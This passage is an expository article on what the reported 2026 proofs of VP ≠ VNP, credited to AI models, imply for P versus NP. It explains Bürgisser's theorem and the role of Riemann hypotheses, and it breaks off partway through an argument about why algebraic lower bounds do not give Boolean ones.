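# What the 2026 proofs of VP ≠ VNP imply for P versus NP and Boolean complexity

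## What was proved in November 2026

VP ≠ VNP is a theorem of algebraic complexity theory, the study of how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute a polynomial. Leslie Valiant conjectured it in 1979. On 23 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic released a proof that one of its models had found, and a few hours later, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* recounts, its competitor OpenAI released another. The permanent is a polynomial in the entries of a square matrix and looks almost exactly like the determinant. The theorem means that the permanent has no small circuits of additions and multiplications, although the determinant does.

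Valiant modelled his classes VP and VNP on P and NP. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes that researchers have considered the conjecture that VP ≠ VNP a "warmup" to P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. P ≠ NP remains open. Because the names are so alike, the definitions of both pairs of classes come before the theorems.

### P, NP and Boolean circuits

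P is the class of yes-or-no problems that one program can solve in polynomial time, meaning in at most n^k steps on an input of length n, for some fixed k. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. The standard example is SAT, which asks whether some choice of true or false for each variable in a logical formula makes the formula true. Checking one choice is quick, but m variables allow 2^m choices. Every problem in P is also in NP. SAT is NP-complete, which means that a polynomial-time program for SAT would yield one for every problem in NP. P therefore equals NP if and only if SAT is in P.

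#P (read "sharp P") is the class of counting problems that go with NP. Here one wants to know how many choices of values satisfy the formula, where NP is concerned only with whether there is one. Counting is at least as hard as deciding, because the count is zero exactly when the answer is no. It is probably a good deal harder. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, recalls in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) a theorem of Toda by which the whole polynomial hierarchy, a tower of classes with P and NP at its foot, reduces to #P.

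A Boolean circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates acting on bits. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem takes a family of circuits, one for each input length. Complexity theorists call this model non-uniform because no single program has to produce the whole family. P/poly is the class of decision problems that polynomial-size Boolean circuits solve. It contains P and also some problems that no program can solve, because each circuit can include facts about its input length that no program could compute.

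A circuit lower bound is a proof that every circuit for a task has at least a stated size. The bound is superpolynomial if that size grows faster than any fixed power of the input length n. Any polynomial-time program can be converted into polynomial-size circuits, so, as *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (2026) puts it, a superpolynomial circuit lower bound for SAT would separate P from NP. It would prove more than P ≠ NP, because it would also rule out polynomial-size circuits that no program generates.

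The smaller class NC², which will matter later, consists of the problems that Boolean circuits of polynomial size can solve with depth about (log n)², up to a constant factor. For a million-bit input, (log n)² is about 400. A great many processors working in parallel could solve these problems very quickly.

### Algebraic circuits, the determinant and the permanent

An algebraic circuit has addition and multiplication gates in place of logical ones. Its inputs are variables and constants from a field, which is a number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, such as the rational numbers or the integers modulo a prime. The circuit can reuse an intermediate result any number of times. Its output is a formal polynomial, which is identified by its coefficients rather than its values at particular points. For example, x² and x are different outputs even though they are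 equal when x is 0 or 1.

The determinant and the permanent of an n × n matrix are both built from the same n! products, each of which multiplies n entries, one from each row and one from each column. The permanent is the sum of these products, while the determinant is the same sum with a minus sign on half of them. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* (2026) uses the example of the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). Its determinant is 1·4 − 2·3 = −2, and its permanent is 1·4 + 2·3 = 10.

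The signs make the determinant easy to compute. Gaussian elimination works because subtracting a multiple of one row from another doesn't change the determinant. In the example, subtracting three times the first row from the second gives the rows 1 2 and 0 −2. The determinant is still −2, but the permanent has dropped from 10 to −2, so elimination doesn't work for the permanent. Gaussian elimination needs division, which algebraic circuits lack, but Berkowitz's algorithm computes the determinant with only additions and multiplications, in a circuit of size about n⁴.

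The best known methods for computing the permanent are only somewhat better than adding up all n! products. One is a formula of Ryser's, which *A super-cubic lower bound for the formula size of the permanent* gives as the upper bound to compare with its own result. For each non-empty set S of columns, add up the entries of each row that lie in S and multiply the n row sums. Add this product to the total if n minus the size of S is even, and subtract it if odd. In the example, the two columns together give 3·7 = 21, which is added, while the first column alone gives 1·3 = 3 and the second alone gives 2·4 = 8, which are both subtracted. The total is 21 − 3 − 8 = 10, which is the permanent. The formula takes about n²·2^n operations. For a 30 × 30 matrix, Naru News puts this at some 970 billion, against 810,000 for the determinant.

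The permanent also matters in Boolean complexity. Suppose the matrix contains only zeros and ones, with a 1 in row i and column j if worker i can do job j. Then each product is 1 or 0, and the permanent is the number of ways to give every worker a different job. Valiant proved in 1979 that computing the permanent is #P-complete even for such matrices, which means it is as hard as counting the solutions of any NP problem.

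VP is the class of polynomial families whose number of variables, degree and circuit size all grow at most polynomially in n. The degree condition excludes polynomials such as x^(2^n), which a circuit can compute with n successive squarings. The determinant is in VP. Like P/poly, VP is non-uniform. Every family in VP has circuits of polynomial size and depth about (log n)², so Fortnow compares VP with NC² rather than with P.

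VNP is the class of families that one obtains by summing a VP family over exponentially many 0/1 assignments:

f(x) = Σ g(x, e), the sum running over all e in {0,1}^m,

where g belongs to VP and m is polynomial in n. For each single e the quantity g(x, e) is cheap, but there are 2^m of them to add up. Ryser's formula shows that the permanent has this form. Let e be a string of n bits that marks which columns belong to S. The signed product of row sums then takes only about n² gates for each e, and the permanent is the sum over all e. Every family in VP is also in VNP, since the sum may be trivial. Valiant's conjecture was that the inclusion is strict.

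### Why the permanent stands for all of VNP

To separate VP from VNP, it is enough to find one family in VNP that lies outside VP. *Meta-Mathematics of Algebraic Complexity* (2026) states Valiant's theorem that, over every field of characteristic different from 2, every family in VNP is a projection of the permanent, with only polynomially more variables. A projection fills the entries of the matrix with variables and constants. For example, x·y + z is the permanent of the matrix with rows x z and 1 y. Small circuits for the permanent would therefore give small circuits for every family in VNP, by plugging the right variables and constants into their inputs. So the permanent is VNP-complete over these fields, and VP ≠ VNP is equivalent to the claim that the permanent needs superpolynomial circuits.

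The proof treats the matrix as a graph, in which the entry in row i and column j is the weight of an arrow from point i to point j. Picking one entry from each row and column then means picking one arrow out of every point and one into every point, which divides the points into closed loops. The permanent is the sum, over all such divisions, of the product of the weights. Given a family Σ g(x, e), Valiant first showed that g can be a formula, a circuit that uses each intermediate result only once. The next step is to build a graph whose divisions into loops match the strings e and whose weights multiply out to g(x, e). The same bit of e usually occurs at several places in the formula, and it must have the same value in all of them. A small extra piece of graph ensures this, with weights chosen so that divisions with conflicting values cancel one another and consistent ones remain. The permanent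 has no minus signs of its own, so the matrix must include negative constants for the cancellation. It also includes the constant 1/2.

The same method fails for the determinant. *The Algebraic Cost of a Boolean Sum* (2025) traces this to the fact that the determinant, unlike the permanent, cannot absorb a sum over 0/1 values with little added complexity.

The constant 1/2 also shows why the field's characteristic matters. The characteristic is the number of 1s that must be added together to get 0, or zero if no number of 1s is enough, as with the rational, real and complex numbers. In characteristic 2, 1 + 1 = 0, so 1/2 does not exist and the construction fails. No other construction could work there, because −1 equals 1. The minus signs in the determinant therefore have no effect, and the permanent equals the determinant, which has small circuits.

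Characteristic 2 thus needs another polynomial, and the usual choice is the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial. It keeps only the products of the permanent whose arrows form a single loop through all n points. For n = 3, where a(i,j) is the entry in row i and column j, two of the six products remain: a(1,2)·a(2,3)·a(3,1) and a(1,3)·a(3,2)·a(2,1). If the matrix uses ones and zeros to record which towns are joined by a road, the polynomial counts the round trips that visit every town once. It is in VNP over every field, and there is no obvious fast way to compute it in characteristic 2.

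### The two theorems

Anthropic's paper, "VP ≠ VNP over every field", is 70 pages long and names the model Claude as its only author. Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, reports its central statement. There is a constant c > 0 such that, for all large m, every algebraic circuit for the permanent of an m × m matrix has more than m^(c·(log m)^(1/3)) gates. The exponent itself grows with m, so the bound eventually overtakes every fixed power. Rewriting m as 2^(log m) turns it into the form that Fortnow and Aaronson quote,

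2^Ω((log n)^(4/3)),

where Ω means "at least some positive constant times". This holds over every field of characteristic other than 2. The paper proves the same bound for the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial over every field, characteristic 2 included, and that accounts for its title.

OpenAI's paper, "VP and VNP are different", proves a slightly weaker bound for the permanent, exp(Ω((log n)^(5/4))), again in characteristic other than 2. Either bound is enough to prove Valiant's conjecture over the fields it covers. The two proofs use similar methods, and both end with a diagonalization. Both papers are on GitHub. Aaronson's post links to both, and Fortnow's links to Anthropic's.

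Faisal reports that Anthropic's bound also covers border circuits, which only have to approximate a polynomial arbitrarily closely. Approximation can be easier than exact computation. For example, ((x + εy)³ − x³)/(3ε) uses two cubes and equals x²y plus terms that vanish as ε goes to 0, but no linear combination of two cubes over the real or complex numbers equals x²y exactly. A lower bound that also holds for border circuits rules out this kind of saving, so it is stronger than the conjecture required.

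Each company published its proof in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. Anthropic's version has about 73,000 lines in 324 files.

The papers leave the constants in the exponents unspecified, but setting them to 1 and using base 2 in both cases gives an idea of how fast the bounds grow. At n = 2^4096, log n is 4096, which has a cube root of 16 and a fourth root of 8, so Anthropic's bound is n^16 and OpenAI's is n^8.

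| Size of matrix, n | Anthropic's bound | OpenAI's bound | Best known circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^16 = 65,536 | about n^2.5 | n^2 | about 2^65,536 |
| 2^81 | about n^4.3 | n^3 | about 2^(2^81) |
| 2^256 | about n^6.3 | n^4 | about 2^(2^256) |
| 2^4096 | n^16 | n^8 | about 2^(2^4096) |

Any circuit for the permanent of an n × n matrix has to read all n² entries, so n² is a trivial lower bound on its size. With these constants, OpenAI's bound exceeds n² only when n is above 65,536, and Anthropic's only when n is above 256. The theorems concern asymptotic growth and have no bearing on how many operations are needed for any permanent someone might want to compute. The last column also shows how far the bounds are from the best known circuits, which have size about 2^n. Neither bound rules out circuits of size n^(log n), which would be far smaller. Most specialists expect the smallest possible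 circuits to be much closer in size to 2^n than to the proven bounds.

The theorems also answer the question in which Valiant's conjecture first took shape, which is whether the permanent of an n × n matrix can be written as the determinant of an m × m matrix that is not much larger. Each entry of the larger matrix must be a constant plus multiples of the original entries. This is always possible if m is large enough, but determinants have small circuits, so a small m would give the permanent a small circuit too. Aaronson points out that m must therefore be at least exp(Ω((log n)^(4/3))). In early 2025, the best lower bound that *The algebraic cost of a boolean sum* could cite was n²/2.

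### Earlier bounds for the permanent

Before 2026, the proven lower bounds for circuits computing the n × n permanent were little larger than the number of inputs a circuit must read. The best bound for general algebraic circuits and any explicit polynomial of moderate degree was of order t log t, where t is the number of variables. It came from work by Strassen (1973) and Baur and Strassen (1983), and *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* still listed it as the best in November 2026. In August 2026 OpenAI published a bound of order n² log log n for the permanent, in circuits without division. Guo (2026), in *An n² log log n Lower Bound for Permanent Circuits with Valid Division*, states it as at least (n²/144)·(log₂ log₂ n − 3) gates over the complex numbers, for n ≥ 2^16. This exceeds n², the number of entries, only when log₂ log₂ n is above 147. In September Guo extended such bounds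 to circuits that may divide, and derived a bound of order n² log n from an OpenAI manuscript of 24 September on writing permanents as determinants. The constant is again tiny, and Guo remarks that an elementary bound of n²/2 is larger at practical sizes. Stronger bounds were proved for restricted circuits. Both OpenAI's August collection and *A super-cubic lower bound for the formula size of the permanent* show that formulas for the permanent need on the order of n⁴/log n leaves in characteristic zero. The only superpolynomial bound among these was for constant-depth circuits. *Meta-Mathematics of Algebraic Complexity* records that the permanent has no polynomial-size circuits of constant depth over any field. That result cannot by itself separate VP from VNP, because it also holds in characteristic 2, where the permanent is in VP. For general circuits, the best lower bound rose from barely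 above n² to beyond every power of n in about two months.

### The status of P versus NP

None of this settles whether P equals NP. A proof of P ≠ NP has to show that no polynomial-time program solves SAT, and the usual plan is to show that no polynomial-size family of Boolean circuits does. The November theorems instead rule out polynomial-size circuits of additions and multiplications that compute the permanent as a formal polynomial over a field. They contain no lower bound for SAT in any Boolean model. Nobody knows how to deduce from VP ≠ VNP that P ≠ NP, or that NP has problems outside P/poly. On the blog Computational Complexity, Fortnow identifies the closest Boolean counterpart as the statement that polynomial-size Boolean circuits of depth about (log n)² cannot compute all #P functions. This is weaker than the claim that NP has problems outside P/poly, and VP ≠ VNP does not imply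 even that. Faisal reports that Anthropic explicitly says its result leaves P versus NP open. A theorem does connect the two questions, but in the other direction, from hardness for Boolean circuits to hardness for algebraic ones.

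## From Boolean hardness to algebraic hardness: Bürgisser's theorem

Peter Bürgisser connected the two questions in *Cook's versus Valiant's hypothesis* (2000), where "Cook's hypothesis" is P ≠ NP. He proved that if VP = VNP, every problem in NP has polynomial-size Boolean circuits. Equivalently, if some problem in NP is outside P/poly, then VP ≠ VNP. For fields of characteristic 0, the proof assumed the generalized Riemann hypothesis (GRH), a conjecture with consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. If VP = VNP, the circuits for NP would also be very shallow, because small algebraic circuits have shallow equivalents. Nobody has shown the same for Boolean circuits.

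### Why depth (log n)² is enough

A circuit that multiplies n variables one after another has depth n − 1. Multiplying them in pairs, then multiplying the results in pairs, and so on, takes the same number of gates but reduces the depth to about log₂ n. In 1983 Valiant, Skyum, Berkowitz and Rackoff showed that every algebraic circuit for a polynomial of moderate degree can be rearranged in a similar way. The bounds are in Bürgisser's 2024 survey, *Completeness classes in algebraic complexity theory*. A polynomial of degree d that has a circuit of size s also has one of size O(d⁶s³) and depth O(log d · log(sd)), where O means "at most some constant times". In VP both d and s are polynomial in n, so the size stays polynomial and the depth is about (log n)². With d = 1000 and s = 1,000,000, the product of the two logarithms is about 300, while the original circuit could have a depth of nearly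 a million.

The rearrangement works by halving degrees. The first step rebuilds the circuit so that all the terms at any given gate have the same degree, which multiplies its size by at most about d². From a gate of degree above m but at most 2m, we can then follow the circuit towards the inputs, taking the higher-degree factor at each multiplication gate, until we reach a multiplication gate t of degree above m whose two factors each have degree at most m. The path can branch at addition gates, so there may be many such gates t, but never more than s. The polynomial at the starting gate is the sum, over all these gates, of the product of t's two factors and a multiplier, which is whatever the circuit multiplies t by on the way back up. The multiplier has degree below m, since the total is at most 2m and t accounts for more than m. The starting polynomial is therefore a sum of at most s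 short products of polynomials of degree m or less, and adding s terms in pairs takes depth log s. The multipliers need a similar decomposition. After about log d rounds, only constants and variables remain.

The number of rounds depends on the degree, which is why the method doesn't carry over to Boolean circuits. An AND gate behaves like a multiplication, so a chain of n Boolean gates can correspond to a polynomial of degree 2^n, just as n successive squarings produce x^(2^n). Then log d is n, so the depth bound is useless. It is an open problem whether every polynomial-size Boolean circuit has an equivalent of polynomial size and depth (log n)². Bürgisser's survey notes that VP would correspond to P if its definition didn't restrict the degree. With the restriction, the survey gives its Boolean analogue as LOGCFL, the class of problems that can be reduced, using very little memory, to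 parsing a context-free grammar. LOGCFL lies inside NC², so NC² is a slightly generous counterpart to VP.

VNP corresponds to #P rather than NP, because a sum over all 0/1 assignments counts solutions instead of only detecting them. Bürgisser calls the name "a bit unfortunate". The permanent, for example, can count the ways to give every worker a different job. This counting problem is #P-complete, although a polynomial-time program can decide whether there is at least one way. This is why the Boolean counterpart of VP ≠ VNP that Fortnow names on Computational Complexity concerns #P rather than NP. The counterpart is that polynomial-size circuits of depth about (log n)² cannot compute everything in #P.

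### The Boolean statements in order of strength

The suffix "/poly" marks the non-uniform version of a class, so NC²/poly is non-uniform NC². The symbol ⊄ means "is not contained in". The relevant statements are as follows.

| Statement | Meaning | What follows from it, by current theorems |
|---|---|---|
| NP ⊄ P/poly | Some NP problem has no polynomial-size Boolean circuits | All the other statements |
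| #P ⊄ P/poly | Some counting function has no polynomial-size Boolean circuits | #P ⊄ NC²/poly and VP ≠ VNP |
| #P ⊄ NC²/poly | Some counting function has no polynomial-size Boolean circuits of depth about (log n)² | VP ≠ VNP |
| VP ≠ VNP | The permanent has no polynomial-size algebraic circuits | None of the others |
| P ≠ NP | No polynomial-time program solves SAT | None of the others |

Most of the implications are immediate. Counting is at least as hard as deciding, so if NP is hard for small circuits, #P is too. A function with no small circuits also has no small shallow ones. Bürgisser's theorem gives the step from the third row to the fourth. Of the five statements, only VP ≠ VNP has a proof.

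P ≠ NP differs from the other statements in the table because it is about programs. It could be true even if SAT had small circuits that no polynomial-time program can generate, and in that case Bürgisser's theorem would give no information about VP and VNP. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved in 1982 that if SAT had small circuits, which would put NP in P/poly, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. NP is at the first level, and an NP problem asks whether there is a y that passes some quick test. A problem at the second level may ask whether there is a y such that every z passes, for example whether there is a smaller circuit that agrees with a given one on every input. Each further level adds one more alternation between "there is" and "for every". Most complexity theorists expect all the levels to be different, and anyone who believes that the hierarchy does not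 collapse must also accept every statement in the table.

Toda's theorem is that a polynomial-time program that can ask for values of a #P function can solve every problem in the hierarchy. The proof starts from a trick of Valiant and Vazirani. If a formula has about 2^k solutions, we can add roughly k random constraints, each requiring the sum of some randomly chosen variables to have a given parity (even or odd). Each constraint removes about half of the remaining solutions, so there is a fair chance that exactly one survives, which makes the number of solutions odd. If the formula had no solutions, the number stays at zero, which is even. The trick uses randomness to replace the question of whether a solution exists with whether the number of solutions is odd. Toda applied it to the alternations of a problem one after another until a single parity question remained, and then showed that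 one exact count can replace both that question and the random choices.

It follows that if all #P functions had polynomial-size circuits, the whole polynomial hierarchy would be contained in P/poly. If those circuits also had depth about (log n)², then P, P/poly and the hierarchy would all be contained in NC²/poly, because every problem in P is also a counting problem whose answer is 0 or 1.

### What VP = VNP would have meant for Boolean circuits

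Over a finite field, Bürgisser's theorem needs no assumption. If VP were equal to VNP there, then

NC²/poly = P/poly = NP/poly = PH/poly,

where PH is the polynomial hierarchy. In characteristic 0, assuming GRH, all #P functions would have Boolean circuits of polynomial size whose depth is at most a fixed power of log n, so NP and the hierarchy would again fall into shallow non-uniform circuits. It makes no difference which field of characteristic 0 one has in mind. Bürgisser also showed that the truth of Valiant's conjecture depends only on the characteristic, so it holds for the rational numbers exactly if it holds for the complex numbers.

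*An overview of mathematical issues arising in the Geometric complexity theory approach* (2009) cites this collapse as "great empirical evidence" for Valiant's conjecture, because most of the classes that researchers distinguish today would be the same. VP = VNP would also imply that PP equals MA, according to *On fixed-polynomial size circuit lower bounds for uniform polynomials* (2013). PP is a decision version of #P in which the question is whether more than half of all candidate solutions are correct. MA consists of problems for which a randomized program can check a short proof of a "yes" answer. For a problem in PP, the proof would be a circuit for the permanent. The program could test on random matrices whether the circuit obeys the rule that expands a permanent along its first row into smaller permanents, and then use the circuit to count correct solutions.

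### The proof over a finite field

The easiest case is the field with two elements, 0 and 1, where addition is XOR and multiplication is AND. An algebraic circuit over this field becomes a Boolean circuit if one replaces each gate with a few Boolean gates. Larger finite fields need a fixed number of bits per element, which changes the size and depth only by a constant factor. In *Dual VP Classes*, the Boolean part of an algebraic class is the set of yes-or-no problems whose answers its circuits compute as 0 or 1. The paper remarks that over finite fields there is little to distinguish VP from its Boolean part.

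*Symmetric Determinantal Representation of Formulas and Weakly Skew Circuits* (2010) presents Bürgisser's argument for characteristic 2. Flattening puts the Boolean part of VP inside NC²/poly. The Boolean part of VNP is ⊕P/poly. The class ⊕P (read "parity P") consists of problems of deciding whether the number of solutions is odd. Parity appears because 1 + 1 = 0 in characteristic 2, so a sum over exponentially many assignments records only whether the count is odd or even. If VP and VNP were equal, their Boolean parts would be too, so ⊕P/poly would equal NC²/poly.

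This still leaves NP, because parity cannot distinguish a formula with six solutions from one with none. The random constraints of Valiant and Vazirani solve this problem. They need random bits, which a non-uniform circuit can replace with a fixed list of choices. With enough repetitions, the chance of an error on a given input of length n falls below 1 in 2^n. Since there are only 2^n inputs of that length, some list must work for all of them, and it can be built into the circuit. NP/poly is therefore contained in ⊕P/poly, and if VP = VNP, it would be contained in NC²/poly.

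### The proof over the complex numbers

In characteristic 0 the argument starts by turning a counting problem into a polynomial. Let the input be a bit x, and suppose that one wants to count the pairs of bits (y, z) that satisfy the formula

(x OR y) AND ((NOT y) OR z).

When x, y and z are bits, x OR y equals x + y − xy, and (NOT y) OR z equals 1 − y + yz. The product of these two expressions is 1 if the pair (y, z) is a solution and 0 if it isn't. Adding up the product over all four pairs gives the polynomial 2x + 1, which equals 1 at x = 0 and 3 at x = 1, the correct counts.

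The same method works for any #P function. If the test for a solution is a long Boolean circuit rather than a short formula, one adds a variable for the output of each gate and also sums over these variables. A factor for each gate makes the product 0 whenever the gate's variable has the wrong value. This construction keeps the degree polynomial. The result is a sum, over all 0/1 assignments, of a polynomial that is easy to compute, so the family is in VNP. Valiant used this simulation of logic by arithmetic in 1979 for a general criterion for membership in VNP, which Bürgisser's survey describes as the link between VNP and #P.

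Suppose that VP = VNP over the complex numbers. Then these counting polynomials have algebraic circuits of polynomial size. Converting these to Boolean circuits requires doing the additions and multiplications on bits, which is difficult if a circuit uses a complex constant with infinitely many digits, such as π.

The problem does not arise if the only constants are 0 and 1, a case that Bürgisser (2026) calls easy in *Intractability of Hilbert's Nullstellensatz implies algebraic hardness of permanent*. One can then do all the arithmetic modulo a prime p larger than the largest possible count, which means keeping only the remainder after division by p. Intermediate results never grow longer than p, and the output is the count itself because the count is smaller than p. If m bits describe a candidate solution, the count is at most 2^m, so a prime with a little more than m bits is enough. The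 classes with constant-free circuits are written VP⁰ and VNP⁰. For these, #P ⊄ P/poly implies VP⁰ ≠ VNP⁰ without assuming any Riemann hypothesis.

If a circuit uses complex constants, one has to replace each constant with a whole number that can take its place modulo p. For example, x² − 2y² factors as (x + √2·y)(x − √2·y), so a circuit could compute it using the constant √2. Modulo 7, the number 3 is a square root of 2, because 3² = 9 leaves remainder 2. Replacing √2 with 3 gives (x + 3y)(x − 3y) = x² − 9y², which equals x² − 2y² modulo 7. At x = 2 and y = 1, the new circuit computes 5·(−1) = −5, which has remainder 2, the correct value. The prime has to be chosen to suit the constants, since 2 has no square root modulo 5, where squares have only the remainders 0, 1 and 4.

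For a general circuit, we can treat the constants as unknowns c₁, …, c_t. The circuit computes the right polynomial exactly when these unknowns satisfy a system of equations, one for each coefficient. There can be exponentially many equations, but the number of unknowns is at most the size of the circuit. By assumption the system has a solution in complex numbers. By a classical result that goes back to Hilbert's Nullstellensatz, it then also has a solution in algebraic numbers, which are roots of polynomials with integer coefficients. Transcendental constants such as π are therefore never necessary. We can write all the new constants in terms of one algebraic number α, the root of a single irreducible polynomial g with integer coefficients. If g has a root a modulo a prime p, we can replace α by a throughout, unless p is one of a limited number of primes that cause division by zero. The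 equations still hold modulo p, so the circuit with its new constants computes the right polynomial modulo p.

Because the Boolean circuits are non-uniform, the circuit for each input length can have the prime p and the replaced constants wired into it. A suitable prime only has to exist for each length, and no program has to find p or a. But p must have only polynomially many bits, or the Boolean circuit would be too large.

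The last step is to evaluate the circuit in low depth. After flattening, it has about log n layers, each of which computes sums of polynomially many short products. Boolean circuits of depth about log n can multiply numbers with polynomially many bits and add polynomially many of them. Dividing by p is no harder than multiplying, because p is fixed and the circuit can have enough digits of 1/p built in. Each layer therefore takes depth about log n, and the whole evaluation takes depth about (log n)². So the assumption VP = VNP puts every #P function in non-uniform NC², and the third row of the table implies the fourth.

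### Where the Riemann hypothesis supplies the prime

The doubtful step is the existence of a suitable prime p with few enough bits. The number 2 has a square root modulo about half of all primes. If a circuit used the square roots of t different primes, all of them would have to exist modulo p, which happens for only about one prime in 2^t. This rarity is not itself a problem, because there are far more than 2^t primes with 2t bits. In general, the degree of g can be exponential in the size of the circuit, but asymptotically g has a root modulo at least a fraction 1/deg(g) of all primes, which is still often enough.

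Knowing how common suitable primes are in the long run isn't enough to determine how large the first one is. The fields that arise here have a discriminant D, an integer that measures how complicated the field is, and D can have exponentially many bits. The older unconditional theorems bounded the first suitable prime only by a power of D. A prime that large would have exponentially many bits too, and the Boolean circuit would be no better than one that tries every candidate solution.

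GRH lowers the bound to about (log D)², which has only around 2t bits if D has 2^t bits. It does so by restricting the zeros of zeta functions. The Riemann zeta function is the sum of 1/n^s over all positive whole numbers n, extended to complex s, and the positions of its zeros determine how far the primes can stray from their expected distribution. The numbers that can be built from α with the four operations of arithmetic form a number field K, which has its own zeta function, called the Dedekind zeta function. Its zeros determine how evenly the primes p at which g has a root are spread. If we count each of these primes up to x once for every root g has modulo p, the expected count is about x/log x. The error is at most about x^β · log D, ignoring smaller factors, where β is the largest real part of any zero. Under GRH, β is 1/2, so the expected count exceeds the error once x is a little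 above (log D)², and suitable primes must exist from there on.

Pascal Koiran used this reasoning in 1996 to show that, under GRH, deciding whether a system of integer polynomial equations has a complex solution is at a low level of the polynomial hierarchy. Bürgisser confirms in his 2026 paper that his 2000 theorem relies on the same methods.

### Which Riemann hypothesis is needed, and which one is proved

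On 20 November 2026, three days before the proofs of VP ≠ VNP, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and of a generalized version (GRH), found with Anthropic's model Claude. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the Lean proof, with about 17 million lines in 175,187 files, passed a full compilation and a second, independently written checker. Despite the similar names, this result does not establish the assumption in Bürgisser's theorem. Alpöge and Claude proved GRH for Dirichlet L-functions, which describe how the ordinary primes are distributed among the remainders modulo a fixed number. Bürgisser's argument uses the hypothesis for the Dedekind zeta functions of arbitrary number fields. Cook (2026), in *Chipping away at the Extended Riemann Hypothesis*, calls this the extended Riemann hypothesis,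 places it one level higher in a hierarchy of conjectures, and says that attention is now focused on it.

The November theorem covers every number field that lies inside one generated by roots of unity, such as the field generated by √2, because the Dedekind zeta function of such a field is a product of Dirichlet L-functions. On 29 November, *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (Axiom Math, 2026) extended the method to fields in which all the roots of g are real, and to CM fields, obtained by adjoining to such a field the square root of a suitable negative number. Neither result covers the field generated by the cube root of 2, because x³ − 2 has one real root and two complex ones. Bürgisser's argument does not restrict α to the fields these results cover, so the full hypothesis that his theorem assumed is still unproved.

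A weaker hypothesis than GRH is enough, because the argument only requires a prime with polynomially many bits. Suppose that, for some fixed ε > 0, no zero has real part above 1 − ε. Then the first suitable prime is at most about (log D)^(1/ε), and this bound has about 1/(2ε) times as many bits as the bound under GRH. Since that factor is constant, the number of bits is still polynomial.

A bound of this kind was available before either November result. On 12 October 2026, Cureton and Thorner proved in *A quasi-Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions* that the Dedekind zeta function of any number field has no zeros with real part above 1 − 1/6000. The AI system AxiomProver generated the proof and checked it in Lean. Cook gives the improved value ε = 1/32 for this result and links to a later paper that reaches slightly more than 1/8. By the estimate above, the prime could need 3000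 times as many bits as under GRH for ε = 1/6000, 16 times as many for 1/32 and about 4 times for 1/8. Any of these values suffices for Bürgisser's theorem, so in characteristic 0 the theorem no longer depends on an unproved hypothesis.

Topologists have already made the same substitution. Greg Kuperberg showed under GRH that every knotted loop has a short certificate of being knotted. The key step was again to move a solution from the complex numbers to the integers modulo a prime of moderate length. In October, Ian Agol (2026) pointed out that the weaker hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions is enough for this. Baldwin and Sivek (2026), in *3-manifold decision problems and Riemann hypotheses*, then removed GRH from several results of this type, including the first unconditional proof that a three-dimensional space that is not a sphere always has a short certificate of that fact. Similarly,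 Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, remarks that the corresponding partial result for the ordinary zeta function already had most of the full hypothesis's consequences for number theory.

### Why an unconditional theorem gives no new Boolean fact

Bürgisser's theorem has the form "if A, then B", where A is a lower bound for Boolean circuits, such as NP ⊄ P/poly, and B is VP ≠ VNP. Removing GRH makes the implication unconditional, and the November proofs establish B. Neither result helps determine whether A is true, because an implication with a true conclusion holds whether its premise is true or false. The contrapositive, "if VP = VNP, then NP is contained in P/poly", doesn't help either, because its premise is now known to be false.

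Until 23 November the theorem had two possible uses. A superpolynomial lower bound for Boolean circuits solving SAT would have implied Valiant's conjecture, and for the six weeks after Cureton and Thorner's result this would have required no further assumption. Small algebraic circuits for the permanent would have implied that NP has small Boolean circuits. Neither use remains, because Valiant's conjecture is now proved and the permanent therefore has no small algebraic circuits. Bürgisser's survey gives the practical lesson people drew from the theorem, that anyone who wants to prove P ≠ NP through non-uniform circuits must first prove VP ≠ VNP. That step is now done and may make P ≠ NP somewhat more credible, but it is necessary for such a proof, not sufficient.

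The implication still has some use for stronger bounds, because the conversion in the proof is efficient. If the permanent had algebraic circuits of size s, all #P functions would have Boolean circuits of size polynomial in s, even if s grows faster than any polynomial. A proof that some #P function needs Boolean circuits of size n^(log n) would therefore give the permanent a lower bound of 2^Ω((log n)²), well above the 2^Ω((log n)^(4/3)) of Anthropic's theorem. An exponential Boolean bound of 2^(n^δ), for some δ > 0, would give an exponential-type bound for the permanent, which is much closer to what specialists believe.

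## Why algebraic hardness does not give Boolean hardness

The November theorems would immediately settle a Boolean question if Bürgisser's theorem had a converse. The algebraic and Boolean settings are closely related. Bürgisser recalls in his survey that in 1979 Valiant studied the permanent both as a counting problem for Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a program, and as a polynomial over a field. If every small Boolean circuit for the counting problem yielded a small algebraic circuit for the polynomial, the new lower bounds would apply to both. The obvious way to convert one kind of circuit into the other comes close to working but fails.

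### The argument and its false step

The aim is to prove that #P ⊄ P/poly. The argument goes as follows.

1. Suppose that polynomial-size Boolean circuits compute every binary digit of the permanent of an n × n matrix of zeros and ones.
2. Replace each logical gate with additions and multiplications. The result is a polynomial-size algebraic circuit that has the same value as the permanent on every such matrix.
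3. The permanent therefore has polynomial-size algebraic circuits.
4. This contradicts the theorems of November 2026, so the Boolean circuits do not exist.

Replacing the logical gates with algebraic ones is valid. As in the proof of Bürgisser's theorem, x OR y becomes x + y − xy, x AND y becomes xy, and NOT x becomes 1 − x, so each logical gate needs at most four algebraic ones. The permanent of an n × n 0/1 matrix is at most n!, which has at most about n log n binary digits (525 for n = 100). Multiplying the permanent's digit in position i by 2^i and adding the results gives the permanent. We call the complete algebraic circuit A.

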